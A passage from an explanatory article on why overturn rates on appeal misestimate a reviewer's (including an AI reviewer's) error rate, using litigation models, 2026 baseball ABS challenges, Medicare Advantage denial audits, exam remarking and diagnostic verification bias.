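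Win rates do seem to change when the quality of cases changes. Siegelman and Donohue, cited in Klerman and Lee's review, expected job discrimination suits in America to be weaker during recessions, when people who lose a job have more trouble finding another and are more likely to sue. Plaintiffs' win rate at trial did fall then, contrary to the no-inferences hypothesis.

Working backwards from a change in the win rate to its cause is much harder. Lahav and Siegelman (2019), in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, studied a large fall in plaintiffs' win rate in federal courts over ten years. They attribute perhaps 60% of the fall to growth in the types of case that plaintiffs usually lose, and they can't explain the rest. They warn that data on outcomes and caseloads cannot definitively identify the cause of such a change.

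### When one party decides alone

Most challenges to a reviewer involve no bargaining. A student and her school or exam board can't settle a regrade request for half the marks. She decides on her own whether to make one. Priest and Klein leave this decision out of their model by assuming that every plaintiff can credibly threaten to go to trial, even if a trial would cost her more than she expects to win.

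For appeals, that calculation is the heart of the matter. Let p be the challenger's estimate of her chance of winning, J the value of a reversal to her, and c everything that a challenge costs her, including time and worry. She gains from a challenge, on average, if

p × J > c, or p > c / J

If a challenge costs 30 and the stake is 100, a person challenges only if their chance of winning is above 30%. If everyone faces the same cost and stake and judges their chances correctly, the expected overturn rate among challenged decisions can't be below 30%, however good the reviewer is. A better reviewer would receive fewer challenges, but each would still have at least a 30% chance of succeeding.

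The overturn rate can even be identical for reviewers of very different quality. Suppose that reviewers A and B each deny 1,000 requests, and that the people denied know their chances of winning an appeal:

| Chance of winning | Denials by A | Denials by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 400 |
| 20% | 100 | 300 |
| 40% | 50 | 150 |
| 60% | 30 | 90 |
| 90% | 20 | 60 |

If every verdict is correct, these chances are also the share of each group that is wrong, so reviewer A makes 76 wrong denials (7.6%) and reviewer B makes 228 (22.8%). The next table shows the results at three costs, with a stake of 100.

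| Cost of a challenge | Challenge rate, A | Challenge rate, B | Overturn rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 38% |
| 30 | 10% | 30% | 56% |
| 50 | 5% | 15% | 72% |

B makes three times as many mistakes as A, but their overturn rates are the same at every cost of appealing. Raising that cost from 10 to 50 nearly doubles both overturn rates, although neither A nor B has changed. If a new program drafted people's appeals and cut the cost from 30 to 10, the overturn rate would fall from 56% to 38%, and a company might wrongly claim that its reviewer had improved.

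The match is exact because B has three times as many denials as A at every level above zero. In practice, a worse reviewer might make a larger share of glaring mistakes, which would raise its overturn rate. But accuracy affects the overturn rate only by changing the mix of strong and weak claims above the threshold, while costs and stakes move the threshold.

The challenge rate is more informative in this example. At a cost of 30, A has 56 reversals and B has 168, which correctly reflects that B makes three times as many mistakes. The comparison works because people face the same costs and stakes under both reviewers and judge their chances equally well. If appealing B's decisions cost more, some of its extra mistakes would go uncounted.

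The example also shows that R isn't a fixed trait of the people who challenge. At a cost of 30, R is about 15 for reviewer A and 4 for reviewer B, although everyone follows the same rule. Most of A's correct denials are obviously correct, so few people contest them. B makes many more borderline denials, which people contest more often even when they are correct. An evaluator who measured R for one reviewer and applied it to another could therefore badly misestimate the second reviewer's error rate.

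### How well the cost rule fits real people

People differ greatly in how burdensome they find a dispute. Eisenberg and Farber (1996), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, cite evidence that fewer than 10% of people harmed by medical malpractice or faulty products take legal action. They suggest that most people find litigation too expensive, stressful or confusing, so those who sue are mainly the ones who mind it least. Such people will also bring weaker cases.

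To test this, Eisenberg and Farber assumed that individuals vary more than companies in how much they dislike litigation. A company seeking profit should sue only when a case is worth the money, but an individual may refuse to pursue a strong case or insist on pursuing a weak one. Individuals who sue should therefore include more people who barely mind litigation, and they should win less often. In more than 200,000 federal lawsuits filed between 1986 and 1994, individual plaintiffs did win less often than companies, and more of their cases went to trial.

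By the same reasoning, a school district whose staff file rescoring requests in bulk might submit weaker cases than parents who have to work out the procedure themselves. The two groups' overturn rates could then differ even if the marking was equally accurate for both.

The Taiwanese data give the cost rule mixed support. A small claim is worth pursuing only if the plaintiff is likely to win, but a large one can be worth pursuing even at poor odds, so win rates should fall as stakes rise. Chang and Hubbard found this pattern when cases first came to court but not in appeals. The rule should hold for appeals too, because people deciding whether to appeal should make the same calculation, and lawyers in Taiwan usually charge separately for an appeal. The missing pattern matters here because appeals are more like challenges against a reviewer than first hearings are.

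### Which results carry over to appeals

The finding that contested cases are self-selected also applies to AI judges, as does the argument that this selection is only partial. If a reviewer suddenly starts making many glaring mistakes, its overturn rate will probably rise, though an evaluator would have to rule out changes in costs, stakes and the people who appeal as the cause.

The 50% prediction does not carry over to cases where one party alone decides whether to challenge. In a lawsuit, the defendant can settle claims he would clearly lose, which keeps them out of the trial statistics. Without settlement, nothing removes the strongest claims, so the overturn rate can be anywhere above the threshold. The rates for insurance denials and exam marks in earlier examples range from 21% to 95%, and 50% is not a natural baseline for them.

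In Priest and Klein's model, a plaintiff with more at stake than the defendant tends to win more than half of trials. When the challenger alone decides whether to proceed, a larger stake can instead lower her win rate, because it makes weaker challenges worthwhile. If the stake in the example with reviewers A and B rose from 100 to 300 while the cost of a challenge stayed at 30, the threshold for challenging would drop from 30% to 10% and the overturn rate from 56% to 38%. Comparing overturn rates for cheap and expensive treatments could therefore be misleading, even if the same model reviewed both.

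Private knowledge still tends to favour the party who has it. If a patient's doctor can tell which denials are mistakes, she will appeal only those, so R and the overturn rate will be high.

Some appeals do involve something like a settlement, as when a Medicare Advantage insurer reverses its denial before the case reaches the independent reviewer. The cases that reach the reviewer are then mostly ones the insurer expects to win, as in Bebchuk's model. A low overturn rate at independent review would be weak evidence that the original denials were sound, because the insurer may already have reversed the worst ones.

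The cost rule would tighten the bounds on wrongful denials if patients followed it. Of every 1,000 nursing-facility denials in the federal inspectors' data, insurers reversed 171 on appeal and patients never appealed 820. If an appeal cost a patient a tenth of what admission is worth to her, everyone with more than a 10% chance of winning would appeal, so fewer than 82 of the 820 unappealed denials would be wrong. If the appeal verdicts were also correct, the error rate for denials would lie between 17% and about 25%. Without the cost rule, the upper bound would be 99%.

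But that assumes patients know their chances. Someone who has just left hospital may not know that 95% of these appeals succeed. If she thinks her chance is 5%, she won't appeal, even if the denial was plainly wrong.

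## How large the bias is where unchallenged cases were checked too

Measuring how well people pick out the decisions worth contesting requires labels for the decisions nobody challenged, and few institutions collect them. Baseball has them because cameras track every pitch, and federal inspectors created them for a week of insurance denials in 2019. The reviewers were human umpires in baseball and insurers' staff and software for the denials, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI reviewer.

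### Balls and strikes

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if he thinks it passed through the strike zone and a ball if he thinks it missed. Strikes count against the batter and balls against the pitcher. Since the 2026 season began, Major League players have been able to challenge these calls, and the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) uses camera measurements to settle each challenge.

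Under the rules on Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. The strike zone is 17 inches wide, runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, and is measured at the middle of home plate.

This is an unusually clean test. The zone that ABS measures is now the working definition of a strike, so there is little doubt that the verdicts are correct. Every call also hurts one side, so one team always has a reason to contest it, unlike an insurer's approvals, which nobody wants to contest.

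Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and won 5,686 (54%) of them, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026).

The error rate for all calls is harder to determine, because most published figures are based on a different strike zone. FanGraphs' *Umpiring Is About To Get Better* (2024) put umpires' accuracy at 92.81% in 2023, using the older zone of the league's tracking system. UmpScorecards, a site that grades umpires, used to measure the zone at the front of the plate and count only near-certain mistakes. For 2026 it switched to the ABS zone with no margin for doubt. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) estimates that removing the margin adds about 1.5 errors per 100 calls and that the new zone adds about 0.5 more. Together, these changes would make an umpire who performed equally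 well in both years appear about two percentage points less accurate.

The closest match comes from the hobbyist site CalledThird, whose *Anatomy of a Missed Call* regraded 379,155 calls from 2025 on the ABS zone and found that 7.2% were wrong. Umpires may have done better in 2026, since UmpScorecards saw early signs that they were adjusting to the new zone. They are unlikely to have done much worse, because only three umpires were below 90% accuracy early in the season, according to Mile High Sports' *There Is No Such Thing as a Good MLB Umpire*.

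If umpires made as many calls in 2026 as in 2025, and 7.2% of them were wrong, the cells look like this:

| | Challenged | Not challenged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls | 5,686 | about 21,600 | about 27,300 |
| Right calls | 4,871 | about 347,000 | about 351,900 |

Players challenged 2.8% of all calls, including 21% of the wrong ones and 1.4% of the right ones, so R is about 15. R would be 18 if the true error rate for 2026 was 6%, and 13 if it was 8%.

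Based on the challenges alone, the error rate could have been anywhere between 1.5% and 98.7%. Using the overturn rate as the error rate would have overestimated it by a factor of seven.

All of this assumes that outside graders can reproduce ABS's rulings on pitches that nobody challenged. There is some evidence that they can. UmpScorecards' *Accuracy and Expected Stats* reports that its method agreed with ABS on more than 99.5% of roughly 1,600 pitches that players challenged in spring training. Those pitches are also a selected sample, but the selection probably makes the test harder, because players have the most reason to challenge close pitches, where two measurements are most likely to disagree.

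### Why R is so high

Much of the R of 15 may come from easy calls rather than from players' skill at judging the strike zone. Many pitches miss the zone by a foot, and the umpire calls them correctly and nobody challenges. Suppose that 80% of calls are this obvious. All 27,300 errors then fall among the remaining 75,800 calls, so 36% of the close calls are wrong. The overturn rate is still 54%, so the odds formula gives an R of only 2, which means players would be twice as likely to challenge a wrong close call as a right one.

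The 80% is made up, but the effect is general. Adding easy cases that the reviewer gets right and nobody contests lowers e and raises R, but doesn't change the overturn rate. For example, R would rise if an insurer began to receive thousands of requests for plainly uncovered treatments, even though its patients were no better at spotting mistakes.

Some errors may also be hard for players to see. Catchers practise "framing", which means catching a pitch so that it looks like a strike. CalledThird found that on pitches within 1.5 inches of the zone's edge, umpires called strikes 52% of the time for the best framers and 33% for the worst. The site suggests that good framing may also discourage the batter from challenging, because the pitch looked like a strike to him too. If so, framing leads umpires to make mistakes that batters are less likely to challenge, which lowers R.

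### The same umpires, different overturn rates

Catchers won 59% of their challenges in 2026, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The gap between catchers and batters is hard to interpret because batters challenge called strikes and catchers challenge called balls, and umpires may be better at one than the other.

Catchers and pitchers, however, contest exactly the same calls. The error rate behind both figures is therefore the same, and in the odds formula it cancels out:

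R for catchers / R for pitchers = (0.59 / 0.41) / (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 2.2

So by this measure, catchers are about twice as good as pitchers at telling wrong calls from right ones. Someone who judged umpires by pitchers' challenges would rate the umpires much higher than someone who used catchers' challenges.

Individual players differ even more. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers with at least 75. William Contreras of Milwaukee, who challenged more often than any other catcher, won 57%. Batters for the Atlanta Braves had won only 40% by September, according to *One key goal for Braves before October?*, and had also let wrong calls go unchallenged. Their low success rate is poor evidence that umpires are unusually accurate when Atlanta is batting.

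The same players also choose differently as the situation changes. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* breaks down the first 4,452 challenges of the season:

| Situation | Challenges | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| First inning, two challenges left | 407 | 60% |
| Ninth inning, two challenges left | 300 | 36% |
| Ninth inning, one challenge left | 291 | 46% |
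| First pitch to a batter | 967 | 59% |
| Three balls and two strikes | 410 | 38% |

This is roughly what the cost rule predicts, although the rule did not fit appeals in Taiwan. A failed challenge in the first inning leaves a team with only one for the rest of the game. By the ninth, teams have little reason to save challenges, so players try weaker ones, though they are choosier when only one is left. With three balls and two strikes, the call ends the batter's turn, so more is at stake and a challenge is worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed.

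It fits less well when the stakes are measured by how much a play could swing the game. Overturn rates then vary between 51% and 57% with no clear pattern, and fall to 47% only in the most critical situations.

The playoffs don't follow the rule in any simple way either. The Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reported in mid-October that teams were challenging more often than in the regular season and batters were winning a larger share of their challenges. More frequent challenges should have included weaker ones. The umpiring probably didn't get worse. FanGraphs found that in earlier years umpires were more accurate in the playoffs than in the regular season, which makes sense because the league tends to pick its better umpires for the playoffs. Players may have become better at choosing which calls to challenge.

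Sports writers nevertheless use overturn rates to rank umpires. FanSided's *How accurate are the World Series umpires?* (2026) listed the seven umpires due to work behind the plate. Nic Lentz had the lowest overturn rate, 48.3% of 149 challenges, and Dan Bellino had the highest, 59.9% of 142. The article described Bellino's figure as hard to understand and questioned his selection.

If R were 15 for both umpires, Lentz would be wrong on about 6% of his calls and Bellino on about 9%. But with so few challenges, chance alone can easily move an overturn rate by eight points in either direction, and these two are the extremes of a group of seven. We don't need to rely on challenges here anyway, because UmpScorecards grades every call as the umpire first made it.

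### A random sample of insurance denials

Checking unchallenged denials takes expert labour, because someone has to judge whether each patient needed the care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes the best such check. The inspectors randomly drew 250 denials of advance approval from a list of every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued from June 1 to 7, 2019. Of these, 247 were eligible for the study.

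The inspectors stratified the sample, drawing separately from large, medium and small groups. They took 50 of the 5,177 denials from the two insurers that issued the most, and 120 of the 2,514 from the nine that issued the fewest. Each sampled denial therefore represented about 104 denials in the first group and about 21 in the second. The inspectors weighted the results accordingly, so the deliberate imbalance did not distort the total.

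Coding specialists checked each file against Medicare's coverage rules. When the question was whether the patient needed the treatment, a physician reviewed the records. A denial counted as a mistake on medical grounds only if three physicians agreed that the treatment was necessary and a coding specialist confirmed that the rules covered it.

The inspectors estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. They didn't sample approvals, so the study can't show how many of those were wrong.

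By contrast, a 2018 inspector general's report found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed in 2014–16. KFF's figure for 2024 is 80.7%, when 11.5% of denials were appealed. Putting each overturn rate into the odds formula with the 13.3% gives an R of about 20 for 2014–16 and 27 for 2024.

These values are rough, partly because the years don't match. Since the 2024 plan year, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, so the error rate in 2024 could be quite different from the 2019 rate. The 75% also includes denials of payment for care patients had already received.

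The standards also differ. The inspectors asked whether a request met Medicare's rules, but insurers also applied their own criteria. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an x-ray first, which Medicare's rules do not require. The inspectors included such cases in the 13.3%, although they could not tell whether CMS would have allowed some of these denials.

The evidence can also differ, because the inspectors' experts worked from the records that insurers had sent them, whereas a doctor who appeals can add new evidence. KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked the required paperwork. In that case, both the denial and the reversal could have been correct given the documents available at the time.

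### Two answers for the same denials

Figures for 2019 suggest that these differences matter a great deal. KFF reports that patients and providers appealed 7.5% of denials that year and that insurers reversed more than 80% of those, so at least 6% of all denials were reversed on appeal. The inspectors' background figures for 2018 show a similar rate of 5.7%, with 86,193 reversals among 1.5 million denials.

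In the random sample, though, only 2.8% of denials both met Medicare's rules and ended in a reversal within three months. So the inspectors' experts would have called perhaps half of all reversed denials correct. The 2.8% is uncertain, with an interval from 1.4% to 5.7%, and some appeals would have taken longer than three months. But even the top of that interval is slightly below 6%.

An R based on the insurers' reversals therefore uses one standard for the overturn rate and another for the error rate. The sample allows a rough calculation that uses the experts' standard for both. Insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that was appealed, so at most 2.8 / 13.3, or 21%, of wrong denials were appealed in those three months. If 7.5% of all denials were appealed, then appealed right denials made up 4.7% of all denials, and about 5.4% of right denials were appealed. R is then 21 /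 5.4, or about 4.

By this estimate, wrong denials were much less concentrated among appeals than the reversals suggest. If insurers had reversed only the denials the experts considered wrong, the overturn rate would have been about 37%. The rates being compared are at least comparable, but the estimate is very imprecise, since the interval around the 2.8% alone allows an R anywhere from 1.5 to 21.

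By both calculations, most people with a wrong denial, or at least many, got no quick remedy. By the experts' standard, 79% of wrong denials were still in place after three months, though the insurer may have corrected some of these while preparing files for the inspectors. If every reversal on appeal corrected a true error, the share left uncorrected would be about 55%.

### Payment denials

The same study sampled denials of payment for care already delivered and estimated that 18.1% of them should have been paid, with an interval from 11.7% to 26.8%. These wrongful denials mostly had mundane causes, such as a clerk overlooking a document or a badly configured claims system. The 2018 report gave no separate overturn rate for payment denials, but its combined rate of 75% implies an R of about 14.

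Payment denials also show that official appeal counts can miss many challenges. Insurers reported overturning 258,524 payment denials on appeal in 2018, less than 0.5% of the 56.2 million they issued. In the sample a year later, 6.3% of payment denials were both wrong and reversed within three months. Much of the gap probably arises because doctors and hospitals under contract with an insurer use its private dispute process instead of a formal appeal. An evaluator who relied on the appeals log would miss those challenges.

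### Borrowing R from elsewhere

R from a setting like these may not apply to a reviewer whose unchallenged decisions nobody has checked. Traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, is an example. KFF reports that the programme denied 72,029 requests for advance approval in 2022. Patients and providers appealed 6.4% of those denials and won 28.7% of the appeals.

If R were 26, the value implied by Medicare Advantage's reversals in 2019, the error rate for these denials would be 1.5%. That is too low if the appeal verdicts were correct, because the 1,323 denials overturned on appeal already make up 1.8% of these denials. With an R of 4, the error rate would be about 9%, which is possible, but the appeal figures don't confirm it.

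In each setting in the table below, the overturn rate was well above the error rate. This isn't always true, since R was below 1 for the malpractice claims, where settlements kept many of the strongest cases out of court. The ranges for insurance reflect sampling error in the inspectors' study but not the differences in years, standards and documents. The range for baseball assumes an error rate between 6% and 8%.

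| Setting | Estimate from contested cases | Estimate from all cases or a random sample | R | Range of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and strike calls, 2026 | 54% | 7.2% (2025 calls, 2026 zone) | 15 | 13 to 18 |
| Denials of advance approval, appeals from 2014–16 | 75% | 13.3% (2019) | 20 | 13 to 31 |
| Denials of advance approval, appeals from 2019 | at least 80% | 13.3% (2019) | at least 26 | 17 to 41 |
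| Denials of advance approval, appeals from 2024 | 80.7% | 13.3% (2019) | 27 | 17 to 43 |
| Denials of advance approval, experts' standard for both | about 37% | 13.3% (2019) | 4 | 1.5 to 21 |
| Denials of payment, appeals from 2014–16 | 75% | 18.1% (2019) | 14 | 8 to 23 |

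## Whether the verdict on a challenge is the truth

The experts who sampled Medicare Advantage denials for the inspector general would have upheld perhaps half of those that insurers reversed on appeal. Either the experts or the insurers were wrong about those cases, or they were answering different questions. The odds formula and the bounds both assume that verdicts are correct, but a verdict is only the checker's conclusion, and errors in it can make a reviewer look better or worse than it is.

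### Checkers who lean towards the first decision

Some appeal bodies defer to the original decision by rule. Deference hides some errors, so it makes the first reviewer look more accurate.

An experiment in Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) suggests how much disagreement a deferential rule can hide. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, asked 32 senior examiners to review papers whose marks students had disputed the year before. In one of the three exams, the examiners left only 20% of marks unchanged. If the exam board had ignored every change of three marks or fewer, 87% would have stayed the same. Across the three exams, ignoring small changes left marks further from Ofqual's estimate of the correct ones.

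Checkers may also lean towards the first decision because they have seen the reasons for it. Ofqual describes a 1979 experiment in which senior examiners re-marked 100 papers that still carried the original marks and comments, and 100 clean copies. Their marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.7 on the marked papers and 5.5 on the clean copies. The original markers were human, and an AI's written reasons could influence checkers more or less. Any such influence makes the AI look more accurate than it is, because checkers confirm some of its mistakes.

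However, hiding the first mark can make the second less accurate. In Ofqual's experiment, one examiner working from a clean copy usually did worse than one who could see the original marking, perhaps because marking from scratch introduces new errors. This happened even though Ofqual estimated the correct mark by averaging the blind marks, which favoured blind marking. Pairs of examiners who marked clean copies separately and then settled their differences did best, coming within two marks of the estimate on 86% of papers, compared with 74% for the original marks.

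### New evidence

An appeal body may reverse a decision because it learned something the first reviewer didn't know. In *Personal Independence Payment*, Davies (2024) told the British Parliament why tribunals had overturned decisions about this disability benefit. From January to September 2023, 56% of reversals came from a different conclusion on substantially the same facts, 37% from what claimants said in person, and 1% from new documents. These percentages are rough because officials recorded only one reason per case.

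Reversals based on new evidence should count as errors if we want to know whether people received what they were entitled to. But counting them makes the reviewer look less accurate than it was if we are measuring whether it decided properly on the record it had.

In the Upper Tribunal's *WB v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2025), the judge told a lower tribunal to ignore circumstances that did not exist when the government made its decision, but allowed later evidence about circumstances that did. A doctor's letter written in March about the claimant's health in December can therefore show that a December refusal was mistaken, but an injury in February can't.

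### Concessions and defaults

Sometimes a challenge succeeds without anyone examining the decision. An organisation may give in because defending the decision would cost more than the case is worth, as some Medicare Advantage insurers may do. If some of the decisions it abandons were right, its reviewer will look less accurate than it is.

British drivers can appeal against private parking charges to an independent service, POPLA. Of the 92,098 appeals completed in the year to September 2024, 37,016 (40%) ended with the charge cancelled. In 23,800 of those, the parking company didn't contest the appeal. Drivers won 19% of the appeals that companies did contest. If POPLA's own rulings were correct, 14% of all the appealed charges were wrong if every uncontested charge was valid, and 40% if none was. POPLA's figures don't include the companies' reasons for not contesting.

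Default rulings can distort the figures even more. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes between users and social media platforms. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user without seeing it. In the year to March 2026 it made 7,378 such rulings and decided 2,907 cases after a review. Users won 88% of all cases but only 59% of those reviewed. The higher figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the content.

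### Questions with more than one good answer

Ofqual's *Making a mark…* (2014) acknowledges that some exam questions have no single right mark. When an appeal raised a student's grade, the average change was only one or two marks, within the normal range of disagreement between good examiners. If the two examiners had marked in the opposite order, the second examiner's mark would have looked like the mistake. Counting every change as an error therefore makes the first examiner look less accurate than they are.

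This problem is worse because most requests come from students just below a grade boundary, where one extra mark can matter. Some teachers called such a request a "one way bet".

The British benefit tribunals may have the same problem. They overturn about 67% of the decisions appealed to them (Timms 2025, *Personal Independence Payment*). If 56% of those reversals come from a different conclusion on the same facts, as in 2023, then roughly three in eight appeals end that way. Some of these reversals correct clear mistakes and others replace one reasonable judgement with another, but the published codes don't separate the two.

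### Different checks for different cases

Medical researchers have studied what happens when labels come from different kinds of checks. They measure a new test's accuracy by comparing it with a more trusted test, called the reference test. In *differential verification*, some patients get one reference test and the rest get another. Bias arises when researchers treat the two sets of results as interchangeable. Partial verification is a separate problem, in which some patients get no reference test.

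*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) discusses a quick physical test for elbow fractures. Researchers planned X-rays for patients whose result suggested a fracture and telephoned the others after 7 to 10 days. A phone call can miss a fracture that an X-ray would show. But 181 of the patients whose result suggested no fracture had an X-ray anyway, and de Groot and colleagues used those results to estimate what X-rays would have shown for everyone. The estimated share of cleared patients who had no fracture was lower than the original researchers had reported and below the 97% they wanted.

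A dataset that combines appeal verdicts with audit labels has the same flaw. Suppose a model denies 1,000 requests and 100 patients appeal. The appeal body accepts new documents and reverses 60 denials. Auditors then check the other 900 denials against the original files and find 45 mistakes. Adding the reversals and the mistakes gives 105 wrong denials, or 10.5%, even though the appeal body and the auditors used different kinds of evidence.

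If 20 of the 60 reversals depended on new documents, only 85 denials (8.5%) were wrong on the original files. The number that were wrong on all the evidence is probably above 105, because nobody asked the other 900 patients for new documents. So 10.5% measures neither error rate. Mixing the two standards also inflates the challenge ratio, R, which is 13 with the combined labels and 7 if every denial is judged on its original file.

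De Groot and colleagues advise researchers to report accuracy separately for each reference test. An evaluator of an AI reviewer can do the same, or have the auditors check the appealed cases too.

### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

Even with one standard for every case, checkers make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong (10%), and a checker reviews all 1,000 but misjudges 5% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. The checker finds 95 of the 100 wrong decisions and mistakenly faults 45 of the 900 right ones, so the measured error rate is 140 / 1,000, or 14%.

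Let m be the measured error rate, a the share of wrong decisions that the checker passes, and b the share of right decisions that the checker faults. Then

m = e × (1 − a) + (1 − e) × b

and solving for e gives

e = (m − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, that is (14% − 5%) / 0.90 = 10%, the true rate.

These mistakes can badly distort an audit of an accurate reviewer while hardly affecting a typical overturn rate. With the same checker, a reviewer that is wrong in 1% of decisions would appear to be wrong in 5.9%. But if 60% of a group of challenged decisions are wrong, the measured figure is 59%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out.

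### When the checker's mistakes follow the AI's

The correction works only if a and b are right for the cases in question. Suppose a company tests its checker on other cases with known answers and finds a 5% error rate. On 1,000 new approvals and denials, the checker again gives the wrong answer in 50. If these mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, about 5 of them fall on the AI's 100 wrong decisions and 45 on its 900 right ones. If the checker finds the same cases difficult, or believes the AI's explanations, more of them fall on the AI's wrong decisions:

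| Checker's mistakes on the AI's 100 wrong decisions | Checker's mistakes on its 900 right decisions | Measured error rate | "Corrected" error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 30 | 11% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 0 | 5% | 0% |

In the last row, the checker upholds half of the AI's mistakes, and the formula gives the AI a perfect record. In the last two rows, the uncorrected figure is closer to the truth.

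Medical tests show the same pattern. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that mistakes in the reference usually make a test look less accurate when they are unrelated to the test's own mistakes, but can make it look more accurate when the two are strongly correlated. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a moderate correlation makes a test with 80% sensitivity appear to have 96%.

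An evaluator may not be able to tell from the data which situation they are in. In their 2019 review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues note that statistical models with different assumptions about correlated errors can fit the same results well and still give different estimates of accuracy.

Hiding the AI's answer from the checker removes only some of the correlation between their errors, because both may rely on the same incomplete record. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was two people's reading of the same X-rays, but a version of it had a sensitivity of 47.9% in another study that used three-dimensional scans as the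 reference. The studies also differed in patients and size, so the reference may not explain the whole gap. But X-rays miss many of these lesions, and someone who reads the same X-ray as the AI will tend to miss them too.

### Human labels for calibrating AI judges

Developers often use an AI judge to mark another model's answers, and use human labels to measure how often the judge is wrong. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show that when the human labels are imperfect, developers who treat them as the truth measure how well the judge agrees with the human rather than how often it is right.

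Suppose a model gives 800 correct answers and 200 incorrect ones, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. A human who mislabels 5% of each group labels 230 answers incorrect, 190 of them rightly and 40 wrongly. The judge accepts 38 of the 190 and 36 of the 40. Measured against the human's labels, it therefore seems to accept 74 of 230 incorrect answers, or 32%, when the true figure is 20%.

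Choi and colleagues show how to recover the true rates if the human's error rates are known and the human's mistakes are independent of the judge's, given the truth. This independence means that among truly correct answers, the human is equally likely to mislabel those the judge accepts and those it rejects, and the same holds among incorrect answers. The example relies on this condition when it assumes that the judge accepts 90% of the 40 mislabelled answers, the same rate as for other correct answers.

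Estimating the human's error rates requires more cases with trusted answers, and having only a few limits the precision of every other estimate. In the example where the checker's mistakes raise a 10% error rate to 14%, suppose the company had estimated b from only 100 right decisions. That alone would give the corrected 10% a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, however many decisions the company then audited. Choi and colleagues conclude that without knowing the human's error rates, one label per answer generally isn't enough to determine the model's accuracy. Their experiments used benchmarks with answer keys, so they did not test this part of the analysis on real human mistakes.

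### Getting better verdicts

To find out whether the AI decided properly, an evaluator should have someone decide the case again from the original record, without seeing the AI's decision or reasons or knowing whether anyone challenged the decision. A blind checker may make more mistakes than one who sees the AI's reasons, as in Ofqual's experiment, but those mistakes are less likely to repeat the AI's, and the formula can correct mistakes that are unrelated to the AI's.

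Having a second person check some of the cases blind helps show how common those mistakes are. If two people each err independently in 5% of cases, they will disagree in 2 × 5% × 95%, or 9.5%, of cases. An evaluator can estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate, but the estimate will be too low if the checkers share mistakes, because they then agree on the wrong answer. A second AI is a risky substitute for a person because, as *JABER* (2026) warns, AI judges with similar training data or prompts tend to make similar errors.

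A second check of the first checker's decisions has to include some that the first checker upheld. Re-checking only the reversals would save money, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a medical version of this shortcut, called discrepancy analysis, and say it is typically not recommended because it gives biased results. In the table of correlated mistakes, a perfect second check of only the reversals would change the measured error rate from 14% to 9.5% in the first row but leave it at 5% in the last.

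Finally, whoever decides a challenge should record why the decision changed:

| Code | Meaning | Error by the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when made | The original record called for a different decision | Yes |
| Reversed on new facts | The result depended on later evidence or changed circumstances (record which) | Not on the original record |
| Conceded or defaulted | Nobody examined the merits | Unknown |
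| Difference of judgement | Competent people could reasonably decide either way | No, but count these separately |

Suppose 60 of 100 challenges succeed, and the codes show that 25 decisions were wrong when made, 15 changed on new facts, 12 were concessions and 8 were differences of judgement. The overturn rate is 60%, but the share of challenged decisions that were wrong when made is between 25% and 37%, depending on how many of the 12 concessions were wrong when made. A blind re-review of those 12 would narrow the range.

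## Correcting for missing checks: verification bias in medical testing

More accurate verdicts don't help evaluate decisions that never receive a verdict. Medical researchers have the same problem, called partial verification, when only some patients in a study get the reference test. Researchers have been developing corrections for more than forty years. These corrections apply directly to AI reviewers, but they rely on an assumption that appeals usually violate.

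### Why some patients go unchecked

The reference test is often a biopsy or another costly, painful or risky procedure, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients who already seem likely to be ill. Sometimes it can't be done at all. As de Groot and colleagues point out, a surgeon can take tissue from a suspicious spot on a scan but has nothing to sample when the scan is clear. Other patients miss the test for unknown reasons. In one prostate cancer study they describe, 145 of 1,000 men qualified for an ultrasound and biopsy, but 54 of those 145 never had them.

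Patients with a positive test get a definitive answer more often than patients with a negative one. According to Alonzo's *Verification Bias* (2014), Ransohoff and Feinstein described the resulting error as "work-up bias" in 1978, and in 1983 Begg and Greenes called it "verification bias" and published a way to correct it.

The error can be large. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* cites an analysis that combined studies of a bowel cancer test, which looks for hidden blood in stool. The test's sensitivity, the share of cancers it caught, was 70% in studies with verification bias and 36% in studies without it.

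### The Begg-Greenes correction by hand

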